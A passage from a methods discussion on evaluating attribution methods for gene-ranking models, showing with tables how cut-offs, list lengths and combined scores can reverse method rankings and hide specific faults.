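*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) shows how much a fixed cut-off can matter. The study measured how well each attributor's highlighted region matched the outline of the lesion in 500 skin images. A pixel counted as highlighted if its rescaled score was above the cut-off. The table gives the intersection over union for four of the seven attributors.

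| Attributor | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI, which scores regions | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| GradCAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

LIME ranks fourth at a cut-off of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its own value never changes. The other attributors highlight different areas as the cut-off rises. Using a cut-off on the score therefore means comparing regions of different sizes. A gene benchmark can avoid this by fixing the number of genes instead.

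The list length can still reverse the order. Suppose two pairs rank five known markers as follows:

| | Ranks of the known markers | In the top 50 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 5, 12, 30, 400, 600 | 3 | 3 |
| Pair 2 | 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 | 0 | 5 |

Pair 1 is better for a laboratory that can test 50 genes, and pair 2 for one that can test 100. Aksoy recommends averaging over all cut-offs, which removes the arbitrary choice but gives equal weight to cut-offs that nobody would use. A curve of markers found against list length lets each laboratory read off the result for the number of genes it can test.

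### Why one combined score hides the fault

A combined score like the one that Zuo and colleagues used can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. The following made-up example rescales two measures in the same way, from 0 for the worst pair to 1 for the best:

| Pair | Markers found | Stability | Combined score, pairs X to Z | Combined score, pairs W to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
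| Y | 34 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Z | 30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.67 |
| W | 10 | 0.10 | not included | 0 |

X beats Y when the benchmark compares three pairs. Adding a fourth pair, W, which is worse than both, makes Y the winner. W stretches the scale for markers found, so X's lead over Y on that scale shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, while Y's lead in stability stays at 0.5.

Fixed scales would prevent this reversal, but a combined score would still hide the reason for a bad result. Each of the following faults can coexist with good results on other measures:

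| Fault | Measurement that reveals it | Measurements that can still look good |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor has learned nothing | accuracy is no better than with shuffled outcomes | agreement, stability |
| The pair is accurate but unfaithful | top genes affect the prediction no more than random genes | accuracy, stability |
| The pair is faithful but biologically wrong | planted markers rank low, or the genes fail in a new cohort | accuracy, faithfulness, stability |
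| The list is stable but wrong | the same genes rank highly with shuffled outcomes | stability, agreement |

If a stable list of genes hardly changes when the outcomes are shuffled, more training runs won't help, because the attributor or the data put the same genes on the list every time.
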